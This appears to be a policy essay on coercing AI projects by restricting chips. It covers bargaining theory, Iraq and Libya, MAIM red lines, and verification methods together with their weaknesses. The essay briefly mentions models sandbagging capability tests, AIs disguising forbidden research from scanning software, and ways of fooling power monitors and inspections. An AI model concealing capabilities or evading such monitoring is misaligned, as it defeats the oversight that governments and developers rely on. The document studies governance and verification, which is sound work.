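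The remedy is to win the spoilers over or keep them out of the bargaining until there is a deal. Pauly thinks this helps even if the spoilers could still cause trouble later, since an agreement is easier to prevent than to undo. Managing spoilers this way is also evidence of good faith, because a coercer looking for an excuse to punish would not spend effort restraining the people who want punishment.

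Before threatening to cut off chips, a government could agree with its allies and its own licensing officials on what counts as compliance. Diplomats can negotiate without telling a hostile colleague, but secrecy would be of limited use because the licensing office, the manufacturer and the seller all have to act before any chips arrive.

### Concessions that reveal information

To show that it is keeping to a training limit, a project may have to declare the location, power connections and number of chips of each of its data centres. Like a register of chips, this list would help a coercer decide what to switch off, and a military planner could use it to choose targets.

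The declaration may also reveal smuggled chips, which would show the coercer that the project has broken the rules and is stronger than it looked. The coercer may then raise its demands or decide that no agreement with such a project is worth having. Pauly points out that even an honest coercer cannot rule this out in advance, because it does not know how it will react to what it learns. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer calls a version of this problem the "cheater's dilemma", in which admitting past cheating only makes others suspect there is more to find.

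Pauly recommends that the coercer privately tell the target what it knows. A suspect is more willing to bargain when the police can already prove what she would be admitting. Similarly, a government could show a project the satellite images and sales records it already has. If the government knows where a data centre is, the project gives little away by declaring it.

Sharing what the government knows makes a project less afraid to make admissions, but it also carries risks. The project may learn from the evidence how the government obtained it, and can infer from the gaps what the government does not know. It could then admit only what the government can prove and hide the rest.

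### Whether restraint comes automatically

According to Pauly, the bargaining model of war, which scholars later extended to coercion, assumes that a target can trust a coercer's promise not to punish it if it complies. If punishing the target also hurts the coercer, a coercer that has got what it wanted seems to have no reason to carry out the punishment. On this reasoning, the coercer only needs to make its threat credible.

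He answers that it treats the coercer as a single actor with fixed aims. Congress may keep a punishment going after the president gets what he asked for, and a government may change its aims after learning something new. Some coercers also gain from punishing a target that has given in. In 1975 Cambodian forces seized an American merchant ship, the *Mayaguez*, and its crew. Henry Kissinger called for air strikes even after the crew's release, as a lesson to others who might take hostages. A government could have the same reason to cut off an AI project that had complied.

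A government that punishes a target by withholding AI chips may also lose very little itself. When it refuses an export licence, the lost sale falls on the chip company rather than on the officials. Even the company may lose little while supply is tight, because another customer will buy the chips. Officials can then keep a ban in force by doing nothing, whereas lifting it takes work and invites political attack.

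The argument for automatic restraint is stronger when the coercer is a company. A cloud provider that cut off a developer with commitments as large as Anthropic's would lose the revenue unless it could quickly rent the capacity to somebody else. The developer could reasonably take some comfort from that, but less if the provider also sells a competing model and would gain from the developer's collapse.

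### An experiment on power and restraint

*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* reports a direct test of whether power makes promises harder to believe. In March 2018 the researchers gave 1,028 Americans, chosen to represent the country, a story set in 2025. China demands that the United States recognise its sovereignty over the islands that Japan administers as the Senkaku and China calls the Diaoyu. The Chinese leader says he looks forward to peaceful relations, but threatens "active measures" if Washington refuses. Experts in the story explain that this means provocations against American forces in the East China Sea.

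The researchers randomly varied two facts. The first was whether China or the United States had the stronger forces in the region. The second was whether China, after settling an earlier island dispute with Vietnam in 2020, had kept to the deal or pressed Vietnam for further concessions. Keeping to the deal gave China what the researchers call a reputation for restraint, a record of leaving others alone once they have complied.

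Respondents then judged how likely China was to contest the American military presence if the United States refused, and how likely it was to do so even if the United States gave in. They also said how firmly the United States should resist. The table shows how the average answer changed, before adjusting for respondents' characteristics.

| Change in the story | Belief in the threat (5-point scale) | Belief in the promise (5-point scale) | Willingness to resist (4-point scale) |
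|---|---|---|---|
| China has the stronger forces | +0.40 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| China kept its deal with Vietnam | No detectable change | +0.34 | −0.29 |

Power made the promise less believable, but it made the threat more believable by about twice as much, and overall a stronger China was more likely to get its way. This supports a trade-off and counts against the claim that power generally backfires. The researchers suggest that the balance might tip the other way if respondents had already believed the threat. The typical respondent thought China was only "as likely as not" to carry it out, which left plenty of room for power to make it more convincing.

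Restraint made the promise more believable without weakening the threat, and it made respondents about 13 per cent less willing to resist. The researchers did not detect a smaller effect of restraint when China was strong.

These shifts are modest. China's conduct towards Vietnam accounts for only about 2 per cent of the variation in how much people believed its promise. But the story mentioned just one past episode, in a single passage, so a long record might have a larger effect.

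The respondents were also ordinary citizens with nothing at stake, while officials and company directors tend to be more patient and better at anticipating an opponent's moves. The researchers expect effects in the same direction among such people, though perhaps of a different strength. They found similar results in a subset of respondents who more closely resembled policymakers, which is reassuring but does not show how the head of an AI project would act with the company's survival at risk. The experiment tested a military threat rather than a supply cutoff, and the promise concerned further pressure after a concession.

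According to *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, a reputation for restraint makes a coercer's assurances more credible because it is evidence of limited aims and because the coercer would lose this valuable reputation by breaking its word. The Prussian leader Otto von Bismarck took no territory from Austria after defeating it in 1866, which helped for a time to calm fears of further German expansion.

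A government that expects to negotiate with many AI projects over many years has a strong reason to spare the first one that complies, because it will need later projects to believe its promises. But if it believes that a single project is about to decide who controls the most powerful AI systems, it may care little about its reputation in later disputes, so its promise would be least credible when it is most alarmed.

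### Iraq before 2003

Pauly tests his ideas on efforts to stop countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, which have succeeded more often than most coercion. Of 21 attempts, 15 (71 per cent) won some nuclear concession, although he counts partial and temporary ones. He does not treat this rate as evidence for his theory, because that evidence has to come from what the targets believed when they decided. An unusual amount of such evidence survives for Iraq, because in 2003 American forces captured recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings.

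After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Economic sanctions would continue until it did. Iraq secretly destroyed most of the weapons it had not declared, along with records that could have proved the destruction. Its officials feared that admitting to the weapons would give Washington a pretext to attack, so they decided to declare only what inspectors already knew about. By August 1991 Saddam was complaining to his advisers that he had given up everything without getting even "a piece of bread" in return.

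In November 1993 Iraq accepted long-term monitoring, hoping that sanctions would end, but they stayed in place. France and Russia favoured lifting them gradually, while the United States and Britain insisted on complete disarmament first. Iraqi officials came to believe that the United States would block relief whatever the inspectors reported.

The clearest test of shared knowledge came in August 1995, when Hussein Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law and a senior figure in the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. He told inspectors about biological warheads and a rushed attempt to build a nuclear weapon. Iraqi officials quickly worked out what he knew and admitted all of it. They put boxes of documents in a henhouse on a farm he owned and hinted that inspectors should look there.

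The CIA concluded in 2004 that this had been a genuine attempt to come clean. At the time, however, it increased suspicion, as Iraq had feared a confession would. The documents revealed more than inspectors had suspected and convinced Western governments that Iraq was good at hiding things and confessed only when caught.

American officials then made the promise even harder to believe. In March 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. An October 1998 law made it official American policy to replace Saddam's government. Saddam had told his advisers that Iraq could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". Iraq stopped cooperating with the inspectors in 1998, and American and British aircraft bombed the country that December.

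Distrust was probably not the only cause. Once Washington wanted Saddam gone, it was demanding something he would never concede, and Pauly accepts that the size of the demand matters for the period after 1998. He also admits that his theory doesn't explain why Saddam let inspectors return in late 2002, when he had little reason to expect relief. In March 2003 the United States gave Saddam 48 hours to leave the country, but President George W. Bush said privately that American forces would invade even if Saddam left.

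An AI project that secretly deleted a forbidden model along with its training records would likewise have nothing to show an inspector.

### Libya from 2003 to 2011

Libya's leader, Muammar Qaddafi, also wanted nuclear weapons and faced sanctions, but in December 2003 he agreed to give up his programme. By then, the American and British governments had used all three of Pauly's remedies.

They had begun by separating their demands. In August 1998 they offered to lift United Nations sanctions if Libya surrendered two men suspected of bombing an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. American sanctions would remain until Libya gave up its weapons programmes. Libya handed over the suspects in April 1999 and the Security Council suspended its sanctions, so Qaddafi saw that one concession could bring some relief.

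Talks about Libya's weapons began in March 2003, and very few people knew they were happening. The White House put the CIA in charge and did not tell Israel. It also kept John Bolton, a senior State Department official who opposed compromise with Libya, out of the negotiations.

In October American and British agents intercepted a ship carrying parts for uranium centrifuges to Libya. Bolton wanted to announce the seizure, but the negotiators flew to Tripoli and showed the Libyans the evidence in private. Libya admitted inspectors within two weeks. Qaddafi's son Seif al Islam later said that this discretion had convinced his father that the two governments wanted a deal rather than an excuse for war. The Libyans still concealed much of their nuclear programme during the first inspection, so the negotiators returned with more evidence, including a recording of the smuggler who had supplied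 the programme.

Pauly disputes the Bush administration's claim that the invasion of Iraq frightened Qaddafi into giving up, because fear alone had not worked before. Qaddafi took American threats more seriously after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but he then bought a complete enrichment plant for $100 million to $200 million. Negotiations began before the invasion, and the invasion made him suspect that they were a trap. When American troops captured Saddam in December 2003, Qaddafi hesitated again, and he agreed only after a telephone call with the British prime minister, Tony Blair.

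This is good evidence that the threat alone was not enough, but it does not show that Libya would have given in without it. The ship's seizure is also hard to interpret, because it pushed Qaddafi towards a deal in three ways. It reassured him about his opponents' intentions, took away equipment he needed, and showed that his supply network was no longer secret.

Eight years later, American and British aircraft helped rebels overthrow Qaddafi, who died in the fighting. Pauly regards this as a broken bargain, though *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* says more cautiously that the United States "arguably" reneged. The intervention was a response to Qaddafi's war against an uprising and had nothing to do with his nuclear programme. But he had sought and received assurances that Washington would not try to remove him, and by 2011 he had given up the weapons that might have deterred the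 intervention.

Pauly distinguishes between fear of immediate punishment and fear that a coercer will change its mind years later. In 2003 negotiators eased Libya's immediate fear enough to get an agreement, but nobody could remove the longer-term one. An AI project that surrendered its reserve chips would run the same risk if an unrelated dispute arose later. Deals were still possible after Libya's fate, since Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015.

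### Threats that are too cheap, and targets that want to look tough

Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain offered a different explanation of American failures in *Cheap Threats* (2016). Drones, contractors, allied help and deficit spending let the United States use force with little sacrifice, she argued, so a threat to use it is weak evidence of how much Washington cares. An adversary may expect some bombing but doubt that the Americans will persist. She found that American demands backed by threats succeeded in 55 per cent of cases during the Cold War and only 25 per cent afterwards.

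*Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, Sechser's review of her book, finds the evidence thin. There were only 19 cases, 11 of them from the Cold War, and the difference in success rates between the two periods was not statistically significant. Sechser also disputes three of her Cold War successes. For instance, she credits an American naval deployment with ending Syria's invasion of Jordan in 1970, but he thinks tank breakdowns and Jordanian resistance stopped the Syrians. If those three cases are not counted as successes, the Cold War success rate falls to 27 per cent, almost the same as the post-Cold War rate.

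Sechser also doubts the logic, because if force really were cheap, an adversary would have little reason to think the United States would stop using it. He thinks the long ground wars needed to defeat a stubborn opponent are still too expensive, and that adversaries know it. In 2011, for example, President Obama said publicly that he would send no ground troops to Libya, so Qaddafi knew how far the Americans would go.

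The recordings from Baghdad give Chamberlain some support. In 1998 Saddam and his advisers thought a full-scale war unlikely. But they did expect the air strikes that followed, and they refused to cooperate anyway. Doubt about American staying power may have made refusal easier, but it cannot explain why they saw no benefit in complying.

Her argument fits a chip cutoff less well than a war. A government can keep an export ban in force for years without risking soldiers, so a project has little reason to expect the government to give up. The ease of maintaining a ban is a bigger problem for the promise of restraint, because the same government could continue it after the project had complied.

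Sechser argues that targets fight to protect their reputations. If a weak state gives in, a powerful one that cannot commit to restraint may demand more, so the weak state resists now to discourage further demands. He later found that states were more likely to resist a challenger that was close by, had attacked them before or could send forces far from home. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* favors a simpler explanation of the same pattern, in which the target expects intolerable demands whatever it does and so has nothing to gain by giving in.

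Both accounts start from doubt about the coercer's restraint, and a better record of restraint would help in either case. They differ over whether a reward would also help. Sechser has recommended that strong states compensate weak ones for the reputation they lose by yielding, and a government could do this for an AI project by offering extra chips. Pauly replies that such payments do not reduce the target's suspicion. A project that expects to lose its supply after complying would expect to lose the extra chips too.

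## Demands a project can meet and prove it has met

A government that intends to spare an AI project if it complies may still drive it to race if the project cannot tell what counts as complying or cannot show that it has complied.

### What makes a restriction conditional

A conditional restriction names the act that triggers it, gives a test that both sides can observe, states the consequence, and says when the demand is satisfied. "Stop building dangerous AI or lose your chips" has only the consequence. A usable version might read:

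"Do not train any model with more than 10²⁶ operations before January 2028, when this limit expires unless both sides renew it. Inspectors will compare the runs you declare with the electricity your data centres use. If they confirm a run above the limit, chip deliveries will stop. Otherwise, every chip you have ordered will arrive on schedule."

An operation here is a single step of arithmetic, and the total for a training run is a common measure of its size.

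If the act is unclear, the project can't tell whether its planned work is safe, so it raises its estimate of q, the chance of being cut off even if it complies. Without a test, the coercer has to act on suspicion, which endangers honest projects and lets some dishonest ones escape. If the consequence is vague, the project may fear that a small breach will bring a total cutoff. Without an end point, the coercer can always ask for more, like the gunman in Schelling's example who might demand a second mile.

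### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The most debated proposal for an AI red line relies on sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang argued that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly every cognitive task. A great power would fear domination by the rival, or by an AI the rival could not control, so it would threaten to disable the project, starting with covert sabotage and cyberattacks and escalating to physical strikes if necessary. They called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

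The main red line in Hendrycks and Khoja's *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) is an "intelligence recursion", which they define as fully autonomous AI research and development, as distinct from today's AI-assisted research. The clearest case would be a huge fleet of AIs engineering the next generation of AI by themselves.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours stopping advanced AI development much earlier, thinks this line would fail. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) lists seven conditions for deterrence, three of which concern the red line. The rival must be unable to do the unwanted thing without crossing the line, and the deterrer must be able to monitor the line and communicate it clearly.

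By the time anyone detects an intelligence recursion, the project may be close to a decisive advantage. A project can also approach one in small steps, each too minor to justify an attack, a tactic strategists call salami slicing. Each new AI model speeds up researchers a little more, so there may be no particular day on which research becomes automated.

MIRI considered moving the line back to the point where a model becomes capable of automated research, but found problems with that too. Developers cannot predict how good their next model will be, and they can improve it considerably after training. A foreign government would know even less. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggested that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, since a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. MIRI would rather deter the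 fabrication of advanced chips, or their concentration in data centres, and accepts that this would delay some of the benefits of AI.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which leaves rivals plenty of time to act. If those projections are wrong, the inspections that MAIM encourages could support earlier red lines. They also deny that deterrence needs precise lines. American generals have never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. They agree that a threshold as empty as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) would not work, but say governments could clarify a vague line through talks. If talks failed, a mild early attack would show the rival that it had gone too far. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI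 Deterrence* gives a similar example. Russia does not know exactly what one of its drones would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but the uncertainty still restrains it.

These arguments are reasonable for threats, but they are weaker when applied to the accompanying promise. A country gives up very little by staying well clear of attacking a power grid, but an AI developer competes at the frontier and loses customers and time with each step back from a vague line. A project that had misjudged the line in good faith would also have trouble telling a mild warning attack from a broken promise. Hendrycks and Khoja also write that rivals disrupt a project whenever they perceive it as an imminent threat, and even a project that controls its own conduct has little control over what a foreign intelligence agency believes.

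MIRI's list has a similar gap, because none of the seven conditions concerns what happens to a project that stays behind the line.

Both kinds of threat depend on the target learning in time where the line is. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that MAIM works only if the people who matter already believe in it, and that somebody may always miss the message. A chip supplier has an advantage because it can state its condition and require inspections at the time of sale, before any crisis. This largely avoids MIRI's circularity for new chips, but it does not help with chips the project already owns.

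### Where to draw the line

| Red line | What an outsider can see | Warning it leaves | Likely way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration of chips | Large sites, through satellite images, permits and power use | Long, since the site exists before the training run | Many small sites |
| Size of a training run | Little without the project's help | Days to months, depending on the number of chips | Undeclared or divided runs, better algorithms |
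| Capability score | Nothing until somebody tests the model | Little, since the model already exists | Deliberately poor test results, later improvements |
| Fully automated AI research | Little, since the change is mostly in software | Disputed, from days to years | Keeping a few people nominally in charge |

Large concentrations of chips are the easiest to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, mainly from their cooling equipment, but may miss smaller ones. Epoch AI's public catalogue of large sites covers only 15 per cent of the world's frontier AI chips. Sales and company records trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to an owner, but identifying the owner does not locate the chips. A limit on large sites would also apply to projects that only want to serve customers, so it is better as a trigger for inspection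 than for punishment.

The size of a training run is closer to what worries governments. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. But Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on developers' self-reported figures, with no independent technical check.

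The amount of warning before a run reaches a given computing threshold depends on the number of chips. If an Nvidia H100 sustains about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly 40 per cent of its peak, then 10,000 of them would take 29 days to reach 10²⁵ operations. A cluster of 100,000 would take about three days, so a monthly inspection could miss the whole run. The same cluster would still take 29 days to reach 10²⁶ operations.

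A fixed limit also goes out of date, and there are reasons to move it in either direction. Training compute at the frontier has doubled about every six months, and Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ so that it does not catch too many ordinary models. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the limit, because they reduce the operations needed for the same capability each year. If the coercer changes the limit whenever it becomes alarmed, the project will see each change as a new demand. Publishing a timetable for revisions at the start would be safer, even if it later proves somewhat wrong.

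Capability scores measure the danger more directly. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), the international debate on red lines concentrates on capabilities, and developers are expected to show before release that a model lacks a specified dangerous one. This is hard to prove. When a model fails a capability test, it may lack the ability, the testers may have prompted it poorly, or the developer or the model may have concealed the ability, which researchers call "sandbagging".

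Nuclear inspectors had an easier task than AI inspectors would. The Soviet SS-20 missile, which the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned, looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25, but inspectors could tell them apart by measuring radiation because their warheads differed. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI has no comparable method for detecting harmful outcomes in advance. Research into the inner workings of neural networks may one day supply one, but it does not yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept.

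A ban on automated research would be even harder to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers using software to scan everything people ask of AI systems and everything the systems produce for forbidden research. But users or the AIs themselves could disguise the work, and the software would have to scan a lot of unrelated private material.

Interviewees in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) were divided over whether red lines for autonomous research would work. One called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Another said that the more concrete a line is, the less it has to do with the abstract risk behind it.

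When a threat comes with a promise, trustworthiness probably matters more than precision. A limit on the size of training runs is crude and will miss some dangerous work, but a project can plan for it and has a fair chance of proving it complied. A worrying capability score could still lead to talks about the next limit. If it led straight to a cutoff, a project could lose its chips for a result it had not expected and could not undo.

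### Showing where the chips are

The project also needs to prove its compliance without handing over its designs, its customers' data or a list of targets.

The United States already has some ways to check where exported chips have gone. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reviews ten methods that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, could introduce or strengthen within about a year. Officials can compare invoices with shipping records, and BIS requires some approved foreign data centres to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Forged documents can defeat paper checks, and officials often lose track of chips once a reseller has them. A central register of chips and their owners is still only a proposal.

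A newer method estimates a chip's location from how long it takes to reply to a message. A server at a known place sends the message, and the chip signs its reply with its own secret key. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond through optical fibre, so if the round trip takes no more than 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. The reply need not reveal anything about the chip's work.

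Engineers have tested a rudimentary version of the location check on H100 chips, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing one. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost less than $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The method does not work while chips are in transit or storage. Someone could also delay the replies to hide a chip's location, or use unusually fast connections to make it seem closer to a server than it is. In March 2026 a committee of the House of Representatives unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks on exported AI chips.

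BIS could also ask to inspect randomly chosen chips, a method that nobody yet uses for export controls. An owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send the requested chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office, where staff would check and return them. If a project had smuggled out a tenth of its chips, requests for 22 randomly chosen chips would have a 90 per cent chance of including at least one that it could not produce. An honest project would reveal almost nothing, though it might reasonably worry about handing its chips to the coercer.

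### Inspecting the building

On-site inspection is well established in export control, and Avellar and Grunewald rate it highly effective. It is also expensive and intrusive. BIS is short of staff, so private auditors would have to do most inspections, but the United States has no system for accrediting them.

Inspectors can be fooled. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. According to the indictment, the men put non-working replicas with copied labels and serial numbers in place of servers that had already been shipped, and one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to compare people's credentials on arrival with those the company submitted beforehand, and to check that the machines run.

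Video inspection costs less than on-site inspection and keeps strangers out of the building, but AI can now generate convincing live video. An auditor can make faking harder by telling staff to open a particular rack or hold up a code the auditor has just sent. Fixed cameras in tamper-evident housings already monitor nuclear material, but a similar arrangement for AI chips would be new.

A project can make inspections less dangerous for itself by keeping AI chips away from military equipment. If it cannot safely show what some chips are doing, it can switch them off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off, which reveals far less than proving what the chips have computed. Koopmanschap and Barten include this fallback in their control regime.

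### Watching power and network traffic

Data centres already measure their electricity, and large training runs draw high power for long periods. Ansari rates power monitoring as ready now for coarse detection. But power monitoring alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and in April 2026 Ansari knew of no published study of how often it raises false alarms.

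Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, reports early results from an experiment on a single Nvidia H200 chip. A sensor clamped to the power supply measured the current while the chip did permitted work, which meant answering users' requests or standing idle. A program learned the normal patterns in the current and flagged anything different. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden in ordinary service, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

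The project needs to reveal very little for this test, since the sensor has no access to the model or the data. But the project must declare every kind of work it does. When Kimpson left idling out of the recordings, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97 per cent of the time the chip was idle. An honest project that forgot to declare something could therefore appear to be cheating persistently.

A dishonest project could secretly train a model while inspectors were recording its permitted work. In the experiment, adding 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 stretches of honest work used to set the alarm level was enough to hide one concealed run completely. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording and later test the monitor with work they knew to be forbidden. The experiment also used a very small model, and none of the attempts at concealment adapted to the detector.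 The experiment shows the idea is promising, but a large data centre would be a much harder test.

Network monitoring could show how much data enters and leaves a cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would capture this traffic for later checking in a way both sides could trust. The design is still schematic, so no coercer could require the gateway yet.

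### Checking the work without reading it

Cryptography may allow inspectors to check a project's computations without seeing them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this.

While a cluster runs, equipment at the site turns its code and data into short strings called cryptographic commitments. The strings do not reveal the data, but they will not match if the project later substitutes different data. The project encrypts the full records and sends them to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and inspected. Computers there check that the records match the strings, test whether the work broke the rules, and show the inspectors only the result.

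Some leading AI chips already have "confidential computing" features that could produce the commitments. New equipment on the network could produce them instead. Neither side has to trust the other's word, but both must be confident that no chip or cable bypasses the system. The neutral data centre does not exist. Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but would be able to after five years of serious effort.

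A counter built into each chip could record how many operations it performs. The H100 already counts them for debugging, but an owner could tamper with the figures. Ansari cites an estimate that a secure version would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Equipment outside the chip might be ready sooner, and Harack and colleagues think it could take as little as several months of focused work, partly because such devices can use older manufacturing methods that outsiders can inspect more easily. They also warn that nobody can verify the entire structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. A project might therefore suspect that a counter from the coercer's own chip company could also be used to spy on it or switch off its chips.

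For now, a coercer could check large sites, sales records and electricity use, and send inspectors. It could not yet check a condition that depends on private computations unless the project revealed much more than it wants to.

### When a check accuses an honest project

Each of these checks will sometimes be wrong, and an honest project will count the errors as part of q. Suppose a check wrongly flags 2 per cent of honest months. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false accusation in a year is

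1 − 0.98¹² = 0.215, or about 21.5 per cent.

Over three years, the chance of at least one false accusation is 52 per cent. If an inspector checks ten sites separately and each has the same error rate, the chance of a false accusation at one or more of them is 91 per cent in the first year.

If any alarm brings a cutoff, a project with ten sites has almost no reason to comply. In the earlier example with a believable threat and promise, q, the chance of a cutoff despite complying, was 0.1. These false alarms raise it to 0.92, slightly above the 0.9 chance of a cutoff for breaking the rule, so the promise is worthless even if the coercer is sincere.

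Most alarms may also be false if few projects cheat. Suppose that 2 in every 100 projects break the rule in a given month, and that the check catches 90 per cent of violations but wrongly flags 2 per cent of honest projects. For every 100 projects, it will on average flag 1.8 correctly and 1.96 wrongly, so a coercer that punished every flagged project would punish more honest projects than guilty ones.

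Nuclear inspectors treat an anomaly as a reason to investigate, and Kimpson recommends the same for AI. His monitor reports only that a chip did something undeclared, which might be a mistake or a necessary change of plan. This caution is essential because a chip that raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours would raise about 83 a month. Kimpson's estimate is also very uncertain. The monitor raised no false alarms while the chip was generating replies, but the final test included less than half an hour of that work, so the true rate could be as high as 6.3 an hour.

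A second test before punishment helps if it uses a different method from the first. After a suspicious power reading, for example, the coercer could send inspectors to the site. Avellar and Grunewald similarly propose using cheap remote checks first and visits when something looks wrong. Suppose the second test clears nine in ten of the honest projects that the first one flags. The monthly error rate then falls from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent, and the chance of at least one false accusation in a year falls from 21.5 to 2.4 per cent for one site, or from 91 to 21 per cent for ten sites.

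The second test will also clear some guilty projects. If it confirms nine in ten real violations, p falls from 0.9 to 0.81. The test takes time too, and a project that keeps training during the investigation is more likely to finish before the cutoff, which raises w. The table applies the earlier formula to a project with ten sites, again with a loss of 100 from a cutoff and a gain of 20 from going ahead.

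| Response to an alarm | p | w | q | Left side | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate cutoff | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.92 | 63.0 − 92.0 = −29.0 | Races |
| Second test while the flagged site pauses | 0.81 | 0.3 | 0.29 | 56.7 − 29.2 = 27.5 | Complies |
| Second test while the work continues | 0.81 | 0.5 | 0.29 | 40.5 − 29.2 = 11.3 | Races |

The second test makes compliance worthwhile only if the suspicious work stops until that test is done. With ten sites and an error rate of 2 per cent, an honest project would face about 2.4 false alarms a year. If each alarm stopped one site for a week, the project would lose less than half a per cent of its computing time. If each stopped all ten, it would lose almost 5 per cent and might begin to see the checks themselves as punishment.

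These calculations assume that errors are independent, but real errors often are not. An undeclared but harmless program could set off the power monitor every month, and repeating the measurement would only repeat the mistake. The project needs a way to appeal, so that it can explain the program and let inspectors add it to the list of permitted work. Someone other than the official who made the accusation should decide the appeal, because that official may be reluctant to admit an error.

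An appeal also needs a deadline. A guilty project would want the appeal to last until the model is finished, while a coercer that wants to weaken an honest project would willingly leave its site switched off indefinitely. One solution is to end the pause automatically on a fixed date unless the coercer has confirmed a violation by then. The time allowed should depend on how long inspectors need to reach and examine the site, and both sides can agree on it before the first alarm.

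## Restricting supply in steps

Once inspectors have confirmed a violation, the coercer can cut off all supplies at once, or impose a small restriction and add to it only if the project continues. Strategists call a planned sequence of such restrictions an escalation ladder. The choice of which supplies to restrict matters greatly, because some restrictions take effect within minutes and others take years.

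### How soon a project feels the loss

| Supply | When the project feels the loss | When it recovers after the coercer relents |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud access | At once | At once if the provider kept the capacity free, otherwise when the project finds more |
| Energy | At once, or when backup fuel runs out | Within hours or days |
| New chip deliveries | After weeks to about three months | Weeks to about three months after deliveries resume |
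| Parts and maintenance | Gradually, over months and years | Soon after the parts arrive |
| Chipmaking equipment | After years | After years |

These times are rough estimates, except the one for chip deliveries, which is based on a company's published figures. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites the cloud company CoreWeave, which took about three months to install new hardware in spring 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year. A project therefore keeps growing for a while after deliveries stop, as it installs the chips that have already arrived.

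Cloud providers already suspend customers who break their rules, and Ansari rates suspension as a measure that governments could use now. It would affect some developers much more than others. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, while Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory belong to companies that own enormous amounts. One provider acting alone would also achieve less than several acting together. Anthropic, for example, already has several providers, and in 2026 it agreed to rent an entire data centre from its competitor xAI. A suspended project may struggle to regain its capacity. Rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026, so another customer would probably take whatever the project left behind.

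Withholding spare parts works slowly. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* puts the life of AI hardware at several years, though some chips fail much sooner. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions during a 54-day training run on 16,384 H100s, and traced roughly half to faults in the processors or their memory. Even if each of those faults had ruined a chip, the cluster would have lost only about 9 per cent of its chips in a year at that rate.

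A ban on chipmaking machines affects a project only by preventing its suppliers from building factories. The effect would take years to reach the project, and if the project complied, relief would take years too. The ban is therefore a poor way to punish a particular act, and a much better way to deny the project chips.

Some proposed punishments are permanent. Ansari describes a chip that responds to tampering by blowing microscopic fuses, which disables it. A coercer could promise not to trigger the fuses in an honest project's chips, but if a false alarm disabled them, it could only offer replacements.

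### Stopping deliveries and switching off chips

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) explains that plans to restrict AI development usually either limit access to large numbers of chips or control the use of chips already in place. If a project's fleet of chips would multiply by g each year and deliveries stop for t years, the fleet ends up at 1/gᵗ of the size it would otherwise have reached. For a fleet that would double each year, a three-month stop leaves 1/2^0.25, or about 84 per cent, of that size, and a twelve-month stop leaves 50 per cent.

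The project loses an even smaller share of its computing than of its growth, because its existing chips keep running during the stop. The last column of the table compares the computing done in that time with what a growing fleet would have done over the same months.

| Normal growth in a year | Length of stop | Fleet at the end | Computing done during the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 3 months | 84% | 92% |
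| Doubles | 12 months | 50% | 69% |
| Triples | 3 months | 76% | 87% |
| Triples | 12 months | 33% | 55% |
| Quadruples | 3 months | 71% | 84% |
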